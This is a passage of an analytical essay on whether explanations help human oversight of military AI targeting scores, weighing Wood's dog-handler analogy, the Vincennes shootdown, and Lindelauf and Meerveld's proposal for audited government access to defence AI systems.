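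Wood argues that explanations may even do harm. Short ones can omit important details, and long ones can overload people who have little time. In an example Wood takes from Rudin, a program highlights nearly the same parts of a photograph as evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and that it shows a flute. Armies might also treat an explanation as a "check box" that makes a system permissible to use, and see less need to train people on the particular system they operate. The experiment with fraud analysts lends some support to Wood's concern about harm, since explanations made the analysts more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions.

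The analogy with the dog works less well for targeting scores than for autonomous weapons, Wood's main subject. A handler learns to predict a dog by seeing, many times, what it does and whether it was right. Reviewers of targeting scores often get no such feedback, so over years of working with the system they could learn which people tend to get high scores, but not which of those scores are wrong.

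Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if this means missing some real targets. An army under pressure to produce more targets may prefer to accept more false positives, and officers can reportedly change Lavender's threshold.

Wood's main historical case is the *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner. Wood attributes the disaster to poor teamwork between people and machines rather than to an opaque system, and quotes an account that blames overconfidence in the system's abilities. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew trusted the system too little. Both accounts support better training, but they differ on whether the crew should have relied on the system more or less.

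Lindelauf and Meerveld, researchers at the Dutch defence ministry, complain in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that companies either do not adapt advanced methods to make them explainable or keep the adapted methods secret for commercial reasons. An army then cannot check whether a product works as its supplier promises. They suggest contracts that keep a system closed to the general market but let trusted government partners audit it, and they want armies to employ enough specialists of their own to use that access.

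This proposal is largely compatible with Wood's argument, because the people who would look inside the system are specialists with time to test it, not officers in the middle of an operation. It also answers one of Sullivan's concerns, since these specialists could tell commanders which kinds of cases the system gets wrong. The remaining disagreement is about what the commander should see for each target. Lindelauf and Meerveld treat this as an open question that depends on the operation and the law, and they warn that even in object detection, explanations often get worse when the data change. The data used for targeting scores change whenever a war begins, because civilians flee their homes, borrow phones and start to behave in ways that were rare in the training data.
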